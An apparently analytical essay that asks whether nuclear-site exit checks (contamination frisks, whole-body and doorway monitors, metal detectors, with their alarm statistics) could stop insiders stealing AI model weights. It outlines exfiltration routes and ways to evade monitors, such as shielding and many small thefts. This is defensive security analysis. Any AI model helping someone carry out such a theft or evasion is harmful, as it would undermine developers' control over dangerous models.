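# Exit Monitoring of Staff as a Model for Detecting Stolen AI Model Weights, and Its Limits for Digital Transfers

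## Model weights, insiders and the two meanings of exit

Exit monitoring means checking people, and what they carry, as they leave a place where an organisation keeps something valuable or dangerous. Nuclear sites use some instruments to detect radioactive contamination that workers may have unknowingly picked up on their skin or clothing, and others to detect plutonium or enriched uranium that a worker may be smuggling out. Some security specialists want AI companies to guard the weights of their most capable models about as closely. An employee who got those files out could give someone else a working copy of the model. Whether a check modelled on the nuclear ones would catch that employee depends on what weights are, who can access them, and what counts as leaving.

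### What weights are and how much space they take

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer's computers adjust these numbers little by little during training, and the developer then saves them as files. Those files hold most of what the developer's spending on data, computing and research produced. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

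A thief who has the files avoids all of that expense, but still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small piece of information that many engineers need to know, and because a thief might work it out from the structure of the files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability" that the thief can run, or train further for a new purpose, without doing any research.

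The developer also can no longer see how the model is used. NTIA, a US government agency, notes that when developers deliberately publish a model's weights, users can run it on their own or rented machines, which makes misuse harder for anyone to monitor than if people could reach the model only through the developer's website or programming interface. The same is true of a stolen copy, and the developer cannot recall it. According to RAND, a leading model had leaked irretrievably once, or perhaps twice, by 2024, based on press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

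The size of the files follows from a simple product:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Rounding every parameter to four bits reduces that to 0.5 TB, usually with some loss of quality. Companies seldom publish parameter counts, so one trillion is only an illustration, but it agrees with RAND's statement that the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) reach terabytes. A thief who can run programs on the systems that hold the weights may be able to shrink them first, and would then need to move less data than the developer's own files contain.

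RAND's report takes as a working assumption, not a finding, that frontier models are large and will grow, which makes copying or stealing them "easier to monitor or prevent". The assumption clearly has some merit. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers or read it out over the telephone, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of the most valuable research ideas in AI could leak through an overheard call or a conversation at a party. But size helps some defenders more than others. Someone measuring network traffic can notice a terabyte-sized transfer, while a guard at a door sees only a storage device that looks the same whether it is full or empty.

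If a company encrypts its weights, a thief could also carry out the secret key that unlocks them, which is much smaller than the weights. RAND notes that attackers can try to steal the key by methods that would be far too slow for stealing the weights. The thief would still need the encrypted files, but might get those separately.

### Insiders and the ways out

An insider is a person with legitimate access who may misuse it, such as an employee or a contractor. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. Insiders' motives vary. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from within US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who claimed to have spied purely for money.

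Recruiting an insider may also be easier than outsiders imagine. RAND notes that a foreign service need not tell an employee whom it represents. It can invent a cause to suit the person, telling an employee who thinks the company is too secretive that the goal is transparency, and one who thinks AI is moving too fast that the goal is to slow it down. Many of the people who cause losses mean no harm, and lose data through mistakes or careless habits.

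In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (October 2026) reported that researchers saw an alleged recording attempt as a reason for AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information. Recording conversations captures ideas, but an insider stealing weights has to get a large amount of data out, and there are three ways to do that.

- **On a carried device.** The insider copies the files to a portable drive, a laptop or a phone and takes it through the door.
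- **Inside removed hardware.** The insider takes away equipment that already holds the data, for instance a disk from a server. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the removal of devices and storage among their attack methods, and cite a civilian contractor of the US Navy who removed and resold computer equipment, including hard drives. He seems to have wanted the equipment, but the data would have gone with it.
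- **Over a network.** The insider sends the files to a computer elsewhere, and carries nothing.

A company can try to close the network route with an air gap, which means disconnecting the machines that hold the weights from the outside world. Air gaps are not always complete. Many secret government networks run automatic tests to see whether data can get out, and one of RAND's experts estimated that about 300 unintended connections a year occur on such networks.

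### Leaving the room and leaving the job

In security, as in ordinary English, an employee "exits" both by going home in the evening and by resigning, and the two meanings are easily confused. The nuclear instruments deal with the daily exit. They stand at the boundary of a controlled area, a zone with guarded entrances, and check everyone who leaves, including long-serving staff and brief visitors. Most corporate programmes for departing staff deal with resignation or dismissal, usually through offboarding, in which the employer closes the person's accounts, collects company devices and reminds them of their duty of confidentiality.

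The two kinds of check differ in how often they happen and what they can detect. Someone who works in a controlled area for three years will go through its exit check hundreds of times, but will have only one offboarding review. The exit check can find only what the person is carrying at that moment, so it will miss files they took out last month. An offboarding review can cover months of records, if the company kept them, but it begins only when someone resigns or is dismissed, so an insider who copies the weights and stays in the job does not trigger it.

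Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend both, in a list of measures for protecting research ideas and know-how rather than weights. They place structured offboarding at the second of their five levels of protection, among measures that cost little and that many companies already take. Screening people as they leave secure workspaces appears only at the fourth level, among measures that they say take a long time to prepare. The gap is understandable, because any employer can draw up an offboarding checklist, while a search at the door requires a guarded room and a rule that sensitive work happens only there.

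### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

The idea of numbered levels comes from RAND's 2024 report, which gave AI companies and governments a common vocabulary for discussing the theft of weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and combined their views with published evidence to list 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could help someone steal weights. These fall into nine categories and include exploiting unpatched software, bribery, and military takeover of a data centre.

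RAND then defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind an operation. It matched each class with a security level, the protection a system needs to stop those attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged. The figures for each class are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Attacker class | Resources behind one operation | Matching level |
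|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources | SL4 |
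| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state resources | SL5 |

To assign protections to levels, RAND asked the experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A protection against an attack is introduced at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. The scores summarize opinion, not measured success rates. The experts largely agreed about ordinary computer attacks, but their answers varied most widely on physical access and the recruitment of staff, which checks on people would have to address. Only two of the 32 experts specialized in insider threats.

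RAND puts insiders in the third class with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only in part. A company can therefore meet SL2 in full and still have no adequate defence against its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The main remedies at SL3 are to cut the number of people with access to the weights, to make the remaining users work through software that resists copying, and to have two independent layers of security. Some experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

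A recruited insider may also be backed by a state, which in practice puts them in the upper attacker classes. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. It has since produced a design for SL5 data centres, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit cross-industry group, has also produced a first draft standard for the level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

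### A testable question

"Would exit checks work?" is too vague to answer, since a check can be very good at finding what passes in front of it and still miss most thefts. It helps to separate two quantities. Let *s* be the share of thefts in which the thief brings the stolen data, on some object, past the check, and let *d* be the probability that the check finds the object when that happens. The share of all thefts that the check detects is then

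*s* × *d*

Suppose, for illustration, that four thefts in ten go through the door and that a search finds the device nine times in ten. The search then detects 36% of thefts, and even a perfect search would detect only 40%. Nobody knows the real value of *s* for model weights, and it would probably change once searches began. Insiders go through the search every day, so those who have another route will tend to take it. Searching is still useful because it closes the easy route, but a detector's performance in trials is a poor guide to how many thefts it would catch.

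It also matters when a check detects a theft. A guard who finds a drive at the door has prevented a loss, if no other copy has left. An investigator who finds the transfer in the records a month later may identify the thief, but someone else already has the model. The value of each kind of check therefore depends on which thefts it would detect, with what probability, and whether it would detect them before or after the loss.

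## How nuclear sites check departing workers for contamination

Contamination is unwanted radioactive material on a surface, such as skin, a sleeve or the sole of a shoe. Some of it bonds firmly to the surface, and some is loose, "much like ordinary dust", according to the online reference article *Full-Body Monitor*. Contamination differs from exposure to radiation, as in an X-ray, which leaves no radioactive material on the patient. A contaminated worker carries the material and may leave traces of it on chairs, door handles and other people.

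Workers cannot see or feel small amounts of contamination. According to the US Department of Energy's training handbook *Monitoring for Contamination* (1997), contamination is often found on a lab coat where the wearer has leaned against the bench. Federal rules for the department's sites, published as *Control of areas* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), require controls against the "inadvertent transfer" of removable contamination. They also require sites to monitor people who leave contaminated areas.

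Checking workers for contamination is easier than searching for thieves, because contamination on a worker's body leaves with the worker, who has no reason to avoid the check. In the formula *s* × *d*, the share of cases that pass through the check (*s*) is therefore close to one. The result depends mostly on *d*, the chance that the instrument finds the material, which engineers can measure. These instruments cannot detect some materials, such as tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen whose radiation is too weak. The department's guidance on frisking does not apply to sites where tritium is the only radioactive material.

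### The hand frisk

The Department of Energy's *Radiological Control* (2017), a standard for the department's sites, describes the exit procedure. Workers take off their protective clothing at the boundary, turning the coveralls inside out and touching only the inside, then step onto a clean pad just outside. The instruments that check them for contamination are as close to the pad as background radiation allows. Workers use them before washing or showering, presumably because water could spread the material before anyone measured it.

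Frisking here means moving a radiation detector over the body. The usual probe is a pancake detector, a flat, round, gas-filled chamber with a thin window. When radiation enters the chamber and knocks electrons off the gas, the instrument registers one count and clicks, so a worker can hear the count rate while watching the probe. The steps below come from the 2017 standard, except the background reading, which comes from the Department of Energy training text *Contamination Monitoring Equipment* (1998).

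1. Check that the instrument is in service, that its last test with a radioactive source is still valid, and that the clicks are audible.
2. Note the background count rate, which comes from natural radioactivity and from the plant itself.
3. Frisk the hands before picking up the probe, so that dirty fingers do not contaminate it.
4. Hold the probe less than half an inch from the surface for beta and gamma radiation, and about a quarter of an inch away for alpha particles, which travel only a short distance in air.
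5. Move it at about 2 inches per second over the head, neck and shoulders, arms, chest and abdomen, back, hips and seat, legs, shoe tops and shoe bottoms, and finally the dosimeters (the badges that record a worker's radiation dose). Pause for about five seconds at the mouth and nose, at each elbow and knee, and at the sole and heel.
6. If the count rate rises, hold the probe over the spot for 5 to 10 seconds.
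7. If the rate passes a preset limit or the instrument alarms, stay in the area and call the radiological control staff.
8. Put the probe back on its side or face up, so that the next person can check their hands before touching it.

After an alarm, the worker stays in place to avoid spreading radioactive material. The Department of Energy's *Contamination Control and Control Levels* (1999) advises promptly decontaminating anyone with detectable contamination on their skin or personal clothing, unless it comes from noble gases or natural background radioactivity.

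The time a frisk takes depends on how much of the body it covers. The 1998 training text gave a minimum of two to three minutes, while the 2017 standard says that frisking an average-sized person may take about ten. A pancake probe is about 1.75 inches (4.4 cm) wide, so at 2 inches (5 cm) per second it sweeps about 22 square centimetres each second. An adult has about 18,000 square centimetres of skin, so a complete scan with no overlap would take nearly 14 minutes. George Chabot gave the same figure in 2011 in an answer for the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation protection specialists. He estimated that a frisk of three to five minutes leaves 65% to 80% of the body's surface not directly scanned.

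Chabot still considered the shorter frisk generally acceptable if it covers the hands, face and shoes thoroughly and takes a representative sample of everything else. For areas where contamination is unlikely, he thought scanning about a quarter of the surface was often enough. Workers doing a hand frisk therefore usually check only part of the surface, concentrating on the places most likely to be contaminated. Moving the probe faster to cover more skin is a poor solution because the detector spends less time over each spot and loses sensitivity.

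### Whole-body monitors

A whole-body monitor replaces the moving probe with large detectors that surround a person who stands still. The Department of Energy's *Radiological Protection Instrumentation Operation Technical Basis Document* (2026), written for a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, describes one model with 23 detectors. Each is 400 square centimetres, about 26 times as large as a pancake probe. The detectors are under the feet, above the head, along the body and beside the hands and arms, with extra coverage of pockets, lower legs and the tops of shoes. A newer model has 25 detectors of 579 square centimetres each.

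Inside each detector, gas flows behind a very thin plastic window coated with aluminium. Alpha and beta particles pass through the window and produce electrical pulses, which the electronics can sort by particle type. The windows puncture easily. Some detectors instead use a plastic that gives off light when radiation strikes it. These detectors need no gas supply, but they detect a smaller share of the radiation and so must count for longer.

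The monitor measures background radiation while nobody is nearby. A motion sensor stops this measurement when someone approaches, because radiation from a contaminated worker could raise the background figure and make the monitor less sensitive to that worker. The worker steps up facing the detectors, and other sensors check the position of the hands, feet and body before the count begins. The worker then turns round for a second count. The computer subtracts the background from each detector's reading and compares the result with an alarm level. After an alarm, the worker steps away, lets the machine reset and repeats both counts. Anyone who gets a second alarm must stay in the area and notify a supervisor. The monitor also checks its own surfaces after each person, in case they left contamination on it.

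A worker's body blocks some of the background radiation that would reach an empty monitor, so subtracting the empty-monitor reading can remove too much and hide a little contamination. IEC's *Radiation protection instrumentation* (2023), the international standard for these monitors, includes a procedure for measuring this error. The standard covers only monitors at which the user stays in place, so it excludes walk-through monitors, such as the doorway monitors that some sites use against theft.

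### How many counts should trigger an alarm

Radioactive atoms decay at random, so a detector's count varies even when the background radiation is constant. If the average count per period is *B*, individual counts scatter around it with a standard deviation of √*B*. An alarm set just above *B* would therefore go off for many uncontaminated workers.

In the simplest case the monitor counts the background for some period, then counts the person for an equal period and subtracts. For a clean person the difference averages zero. Both counts vary, however, and their variances add up to 2*B*, which gives the difference a standard deviation of √(2*B*). In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. A monitor that may stop 5% of clean people thus needs an alarm threshold of

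*L*<sub>C</sub> = 1.645 √(2*B*) = 2.33 √*B*

counts above background. Contamination that adds exactly this many counts on average would set off the alarm only about half the time, because random variation is as likely to push the result down as up. The detection limit, the smallest amount an instrument will find with a stated probability, must be higher. Let *L*<sub>D</sub> be the average number of extra counts from contamination that the monitor catches 95% of the time. Those extra counts vary too, so the variance becomes *L*<sub>D</sub> + 2*B*, and the condition is

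*L*<sub>D</sub> = *L*<sub>C</sub> + 1.645 √(*L*<sub>D</sub> + 2*B*)

Moving *L*<sub>C</sub> to the left and squaring both sides makes the *L*<sub>C</sub>² terms cancel, which leaves

*L*<sub>D</sub> = 1.645² + 2*L*<sub>C</sub> = 2.71 + 4.65 √*B*

With a background of 60 counts, the threshold is about 18 counts above background and the detection limit is about 39 above it. If the background reading was exactly 60, the alarm sounds at about 78 counts. A clean person who happens to produce 80 counts will set it off, and a contaminated person whose true average is 75 will more often than not pass without an alarm.

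A site can lower the limit by measuring the background for much longer than it measures the person. If the background average is practically exact, only the person's count varies, and the formulas become 1.645√*B* and 2.71 + 3.29√*B*. For a background of 60 counts, they give about 13 and 28. This is one reason for a whole-body monitor to keep measuring the background whenever it is empty.

### Why a moving probe misses so much

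A frisk probe measures each spot for far less time. A 1.75-inch probe moving at 2 inches per second is over any point on the skin for at most 1.75 ÷ 2 = 0.875 seconds. With a background of 60 counts per minute, it registers on average less than one background count in that time. The table applies the equal-time formulas to a full minute over one spot, a ten-second pause and a single pass.

| Time over the spot | Average background counts | Threshold (extra counts) | Detection limit (extra counts) | Detection limit as a rate |
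|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60 | 18 | 39 | 39 per minute |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 7 | 17 | about 105 per minute |
| 0.875 seconds | 0.9 | 2 | 7 | about 480 per minute |

The bottom row is only approximate, because the square-root formulas treat counts as a smooth bell curve, which works tolerably for 60 counts but badly for fewer than one. Actual counts are whole numbers, so no threshold for such a short count can flag exactly 5% of clean spots. With an average of 0.875, the background alone produces three or more counts 5.9% of the time and four or more 1.2% of the time.

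Even the stricter rule would cause frequent interruptions. A four-minute frisk covers about 270 probe-widths of skin, and background radiation would produce four or more counts over roughly three of them. Workers are instructed to pause for 5 to 10 seconds because a longer count separates a real source from a chance cluster of clicks. The pause does not help detect contamination that causes no audible rise.

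### What official guides require

A detection limit in counts is of little use until it is converted into an amount of material. Official guides give this amount in disintegrations per minute (dpm), the number of atoms that decay each minute, over 100 square centimetres of surface. The Department of Energy's 1999 guidance says that frisking equipment should be able to detect total contamination at or below a set of published values, and it encourages sites to use automatic monitors that meet the same test. In the department's standards, "should" means a proven practice, not a legal duty. A Department of Energy handbook (1999) reprints the values from the federal regulation, including those for the two groups below.

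| Material | Removable contamination | Total contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Most beta and gamma emitters | 1,000 dpm per 100 cm² | 5,000 dpm per 100 cm² |
| Plutonium and other transuranic elements | 20 dpm per 100 cm² | 500 dpm per 100 cm² |

Whether a hand frisk can detect 5,000 dpm depends on how concentrated the contamination is. If the probe registers one count for every ten disintegrations beneath it, 5,000 dpm in one small spot adds 500 counts per minute, or about seven in a single 0.875-second pass, which is roughly the probe's detection limit. If the same amount is spread evenly over 100 square centimetres, the probe covers less than a sixth of it at a time and gains only about one count per pass, which a worker would probably not notice. Pausing over the patch for ten seconds would add about 13 counts, fewer than the 17 needed for reliable detection, but a full minute would be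 enough.

Chabot thought contamination on people would probably be in small spots, which a frisk detects better than a whole-body monitor does. The monitor is better at detecting a thin film, because one of its detectors can face the entire patch and count it for much longer than a passing probe can.

### False alarms over many detectors

A whole-body monitor makes many measurements of each person, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. If a single detector wrongly alarms with probability *p*, a clean person passes all *N* detectors with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, provided that the detectors behave independently. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

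1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

With twenty detectors, each with a 0.1% false alarm probability, a clean worker has about a 2% chance of setting off an alarm. At the 5% used above, the chance would be 64%, and most clean workers would fail. Real monitors therefore need a much lower false alarm probability for each detector. The manufacturer Mirion (2022) gives an example with a false alarm probability of 0.135%, a detection probability of about 97.7% and a beta alarm at 5,000 dpm, as in the federal table. Those probabilities correspond to 3 and 2 standard deviations, instead of 1.645 for both. In the equal-time calculation with 60 background counts, they raise the threshold from 18 to about 33 counts and the detection limit from 39 to about 60. A site that wants fewer false alarms must either accept a higher detection limit or make workers stand in the monitor longer.

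Repeating the count after an alarm reduces false alarms. If 2% of clean workers fail by chance and the two results are independent, only 0.04% fail twice. An exit that handles 1,000 clean people a day would then have about 20 repeat counts daily and one unnecessary call to a supervisor every two or three days. Requiring two alarms also misses more contaminated workers, since someone whose contamination triggers the alarm 95% of the time will trigger it twice in a row only about 90% of the time.

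Confirming that a monitor has a low false alarm rate takes many trials. NIST, the US standards institute, advises testers to calculate the number of trials from the required rate and the confidence they want. By the binomial formula, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks of clean subjects without a false alarm.

Repeating the check does not remove every unwanted alarm, because some are caused by real radioactivity. Radon, a natural radioactive gas, leaves decay products on clothing, and patients may carry radioactive substances from a medical procedure. A Mirion paper on radon and the company's whole-body monitors cites industry guidance that lets a plant set radon-contaminated clothing aside until the radioactivity fades. Radioactive material taken into the body can also set off the alarm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees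 US civilian reactors, says that plants should evaluate these intakes and that at least one operator planned to use its exit monitors to find them.

### A willing worker and a substance that emits a signal

These checks work because workers want to know if they are contaminated. The material threatens their health and could end up in their homes, so training and posted instructions are usually enough. The Department of Energy lets trained workers frisk themselves and their own notebooks, pens and jewellery. Someone who wanted to evade such a check could skip a pocket or hurry the probe. A list of rule violations from EFCOG, a group of contractors at the department's sites, includes a worker who insisted that a posted area was clean and would not check himself on leaving, and a technician who falsified survey records. Sites treat such conduct as a breach of discipline, and the instruments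 do not prevent it.

Exit checks are also easier because radioactive material constantly gives off radiation that no one can turn off. A detector can pick it up regardless of the worker's job or intentions, and more material produces a stronger signal. Stored data gives off no such signal, so someone has to find the drive that holds it, open it and know what to look for.

The closest parallel in data security is accidental carry-out. An engineer might copy a project folder to a personal laptop to work at home, forget about it, and carry the laptop in and out for months. This person would probably welcome a reminder. A company could ask staff to run a program that looks for its files on their laptops, and let them delete any it finds without penalty. Like a frisk for contamination, the check would rely on goodwill and could be fast and routine. But it would need the laptop owner's permission,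 and labels or other marks by which the program could recognise company files. Deleting the files is also a weaker remedy than washing off contamination, because an automatic backup may already have copied them.

Even this parallel covers only a small part of weight theft. An engineer is unlikely to have two terabytes of weights on a laptop without noticing, but could easily have an encryption key, a password or a small experimental model there by mistake. A company that checked departing staff the way nuclear sites check for contamination would mostly recover such items from careless employees. An employee who had copied the weights on purpose could leave the drive out of the check.

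## How nuclear sites search departing workers for stolen material

Sites that hold plutonium or enriched uranium, which US regulations call special nuclear material, search people on the way out with a doorway monitor, a walk-through radiation detector designed to detect concealed material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the rules for civilian sites in the United States. Its *Special Nuclear Material Doorway Monitors* (2015), better known as Regulatory Guide 5.27, describes search methods that the agency accepts. It replaced a 1974 version and is still current. In the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2025), staff reported no known problems with the guide and no plan to update it. The guide is advisory, so a plant may use another method if it satisfies the binding regulations in the eCFR's *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*.

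### Built for a person who is hiding something

A thief would probably carry the material in packaging and under clothes, which can stop the alpha and beta particles that contamination monitors detect. *An Applications Guide to Pedestrian SNM Monitors* (Fehlau, 1986), a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, explains that doorway monitors therefore detect gamma rays and neutrons, which penetrate packaging and the cabinets around the detectors. Most monitors detect gamma rays with scintillators, materials that emit light when radiation strikes them. Newer monitors often also have tubes of helium-3 gas to detect neutrons. The NRC considers Geiger counters less suitable because they register a smaller share of the radiation.

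A doorway monitor also has less time to count than a whole-body monitor. According to Fehlau, someone walking through at normal speed gives it a second or two, and hidden material is close to the detectors for only part of that. A longer count lets the monitor detect weaker sources. Over *t* seconds, counts from a source grow in proportion to *t*, while random scatter in the background count grows only in proportion to √*t*. The strength of the weakest detectable source is therefore proportional to 1/√*t*, so counting for four seconds instead of one halves it.

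Walk-through monitors were by far the most common type in Fehlau's time because workers want to leave quickly at the end of a shift. The NRC now recommends that each person stay still long enough for the device to work properly. A monitor that needs a longer count than walking pace allows should have a pressure pad and a timer, and sound an alarm when someone steps off the pad early.

The NRC also recommends guarding against attempts to defeat the equipment. It advises plants to make the controls tamper-safe or keep the monitor behind locked and alarmed doors when it is unattended, watch the cables that carry the alarm signal, and provide backup power. It also advises them to build the passage so that nobody can pass an object over, around or under the detection area.

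### Closing the other exits

Unlike a contaminated worker, a thief has a reason to avoid the exit check. Sites must therefore raise *s*, the share of cases that go through the check, by closing every route that bypasses a search.

Under the regulations in the eCFR, a plant with the most sensitive nuclear material may store or process it only in a material access area. This is a guarded zone inside a larger protected area, and anyone who wants to reach the material must pass at least three physical barriers. The barriers direct people towards a few control points, and emergency exits have alarms. At least two people must be present in the area, and they may do only necessary maintenance or work that requires access to the material or its equipment.

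Sites also search objects leaving the area. At least two people whose own work doesn't give them access to the area check vehicles, packages, tools, equipment and rubbish for hidden material. Two people without access to the processing and storage areas scan and seal drums of contaminated waste. A plant also has to send some material out legitimately. Before each shipment leaves, staff check the type and amount of material, the person removing it and the time against an approved schedule.

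These rules can bring *s* close to one because plutonium and uranium are solids or contained liquids that must physically cross the site boundary. An AI company could apply the same rules to every laptop, drive and other piece of equipment leaving a server room. A file sent over a network would not pass through any of these control points.

### The alarm rule

Like a whole-body monitor, a doorway monitor measures the background while it is empty. A pressure pad or a broken light beam indicates when someone has entered. Let *B* be the average background count over the counting period and *G* the count with a person inside. The alarm sounds if

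*G* > *B* + *n*√*B*

The term √*B* is the normal random scatter of the background count, as in a contamination monitor. The site or manufacturer chooses *n*, which the NRC says is usually 4 to 10.

With a background of 100 counts and *n* = 4, the threshold is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. A source that adds an average of 40 counts brings the average total to the threshold, so the monitor detects it about half the time. It detects a source that adds 60 counts about 94% of the time, and one that adds 80 almost always. Raising *n* to 10 would move the threshold to 200, and a source would then have to add 100 counts to be detected about half the time.

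A contamination monitor with the same background, set to stop 5% of clean people, would alarm at about 116 counts. At a security gate that 4,000 people pass through in a shift, it would stop about 200 innocent workers, which would be intolerable. With *n* = 4, the threshold is 140 counts, and a clean person exceeds it about once in 16,000 passes, or one false alarm every four shifts. Fehlau thought it reasonable to expect an average of no more than one false alarm per eight-hour shift, even with several thousand passes.

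The rule keeps the false alarm rate roughly steady as the background changes, but it makes the monitor less sensitive when the background is high. If the background rises from 100 counts to 400, the threshold becomes 480, and a source must add 80 counts, twice as many as before, to have an even chance of setting off the alarm. Fehlau pointed out that a designer could instead keep the sensitivity constant and accept more false alarms at high background. The NRC advises updating the background measurement at least every 15 minutes, sounding a separate alarm when the background is too high, and not using the monitor until the background falls.

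### The plutonium test

Testers check that a monitor is sensitive enough with half a gram of plutonium, mostly plutonium-239, in a brass case. The NRC asks for a 50% probability of detection at a 95% confidence limit, and a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Monitors for highly enriched uranium must meet the same two percentages.

The standard of an even chance of detection applies to a very small piece of bomb material. A weapon takes kilograms, and detection becomes nearly certain once the signal is well above the level that the monitor catches half the time, as the example with 60 and 80 extra counts shows.

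The confidence limit is needed because testers have to estimate the true detection probability from a limited number of passes, and a poor monitor can do well by chance. If the true probability is exactly 50%, the monitor detects the source in five passes out of five with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so five detections in five passes show with 95% confidence that the true probability is above 50%. In a test of 20 passes, at least 15 must set off the alarm to support the same conclusion.

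Fehlau recommended about 20 test passes every three months, with real nuclear material in one of the places on the body where the monitor is least able to detect it. The NRC also calls for recalibration at least every three months and a quick daily check that the detector works. The 0.1% limit on false alarms is looser than Fehlau's expectation, since it would allow up to four false alarms in a shift with 4,000 passes.

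### From alarm to body search

An alarm starts a sequence that becomes more intrusive only if the evidence persists. The NRC describes it as follows.

1. The person walks through a second time.
2. If the monitor does not alarm again, the person makes a third pass to confirm that there is nothing to find.
3. If the second pass also sets off the alarm, guards hold the person and search the body, typically with a hand-held radiation monitor, to locate and identify the source.
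4. If the hand-held monitor finds nothing, staff test it on a known source. If it responds properly, they suspect the doorway monitor, which they test and, if necessary, repair.
5. Guards release the person once they have confirmed that there is no special nuclear material. If the cause may be contamination, radiation safety staff check.
6. If the source is special nuclear material, the security force responds.

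The repeat passes reduce needless searches of innocent workers. Suppose that each pass has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and that an alarm on either repeat pass leads to a search. A clean worker then has about a two in a million chance of a body search each time they leave. If the monitor detects a strong source on 94% of passes, the full sequence still leads to a search nearly 94% of the time. But for a source at the limit of detection, the repeat passes lower the chance of a search from 50% to 37.5%, because some carriers who set off the first alarm will pass twice without setting off another.

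Hand-held monitors are potentially the most sensitive, according to Fehlau, because a guard can bring one within a few inches of the hidden material. The guard listens for repeated alarms over one part of the body, so one or two false alarms a minute don't matter. But a tired or badly trained guard may miss a spot, whereas a doorway monitor searches about equally well every time. In 1986 a hand-held unit cost $2,000 or less and a simple doorway monitor about $20,000, but training and supervising the guards soon made the hand-held unit expensive. Sites use doorway monitors to search everyone and hand-held ones when a doorway monitor sounds an alarm or breaks down.

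Two armed guards must attend the monitor at plants that hold a formula quantity, the amount of nuclear material that triggers the strictest protection under US regulations. One may operate the equipment while the other watches from a protected enclosure next to it.

### Metal detectors and the second search

Metal can absorb some of the radiation from nuclear material, so a thief might use it as a shield. Sites therefore put a metal detector beside the radiation detector, since any metal added to weaken the radiation signal strengthens the metal detector's signal. *Detection of Insider Acts in a Nuclear Facility* (Snell, 2010), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, says the purpose of the metal detector at an exit is to detect such shielding.

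To test the metal detector under the NRC's guidance, testers divide the whole opening into channels no more than six inches square. They then push the smallest metal object the detector has to find through every channel at walking speed, for instance on a wooden rod. The detector passes only if it responds in all of them. An opening 30 inches wide and 78 inches high has 65 channels, so this test can reveal a blind spot that a few walks through the middle would miss. The detector must also find the object on a person in three trials out of three.

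The regulations in the eCFR require everyone leaving a material access area to undergo at least two separate searches for concealed material, and the metal detector can count as one. A second search helps more when it differs from the first. If two searches each find half of all thefts, and their failures are unrelated, together they find 75%. Two identical radiation detectors in a row would probably do worse, because whatever hides the material from one may hide it from the other. If an area contains only material in alloys or sealed capsules, the plant may do the second search at random.

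Separate searches also make it harder for security staff to steal material or help someone else steal it. In *Probabilistic Basis and Assessment Methodology For Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Materials* (2008), Durán and Wyss ranked the possible insiders at an imaginary plant. They put the security police first, because officers can go almost anywhere, staff the security posts and decide what an alarm means. They put the custodian who moves the material and takes the inventory second. The regulations forbid a member of the security staff to control more than one of the overlapping parts of a protection system at a time, if that could defeat the system. An AI company that searches its engineers at the door would face the same risk from its guards.

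The United States may soon loosen some of its rules. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed letting power reactors choose their own methods for searching people, vehicles and materials. It also proposed replacing "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in its general objective for physical protection, but it regards the two phrases as equivalent in practice, so the new wording may change little. The proposal was probably still pending in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, called a different measure the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

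### Many small thefts

An insider does not need to take everything at once. In a protracted theft, the person removes small amounts over weeks or months, as a worker at the Luch nuclear institute in Russia did with enriched uranium. Each amount gives the monitor a weaker signal, but each trip also gives it another chance. If the door catches each trip with probability *d*, and the trips are independent, the thief escapes detection on all *k* trips with probability

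(1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *d* = 0.5, the chance that five trips all succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A monitor that catches the test piece only half the time can therefore still be a serious obstacle to someone who has to make repeated trips. Even a monitor with *d* = 0.1 would catch 95% of thieves who attempted 29 trips.

All of this assumes that detection on each trip is independent of the others, which is reasonable for random variation in counts but not for a thief's method. Suppose that half of all thieves use a method that the monitor always detects, and the other half use one that it never detects. The average detection rate on the first trip is still 50%, but half of the thieves escape however many trips they make. A site can look for such blind spots with tests like the honeycomb, and can vary its searches. The NRC suggests random searches at the outer boundary as well, including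 of bags and other items people carry.

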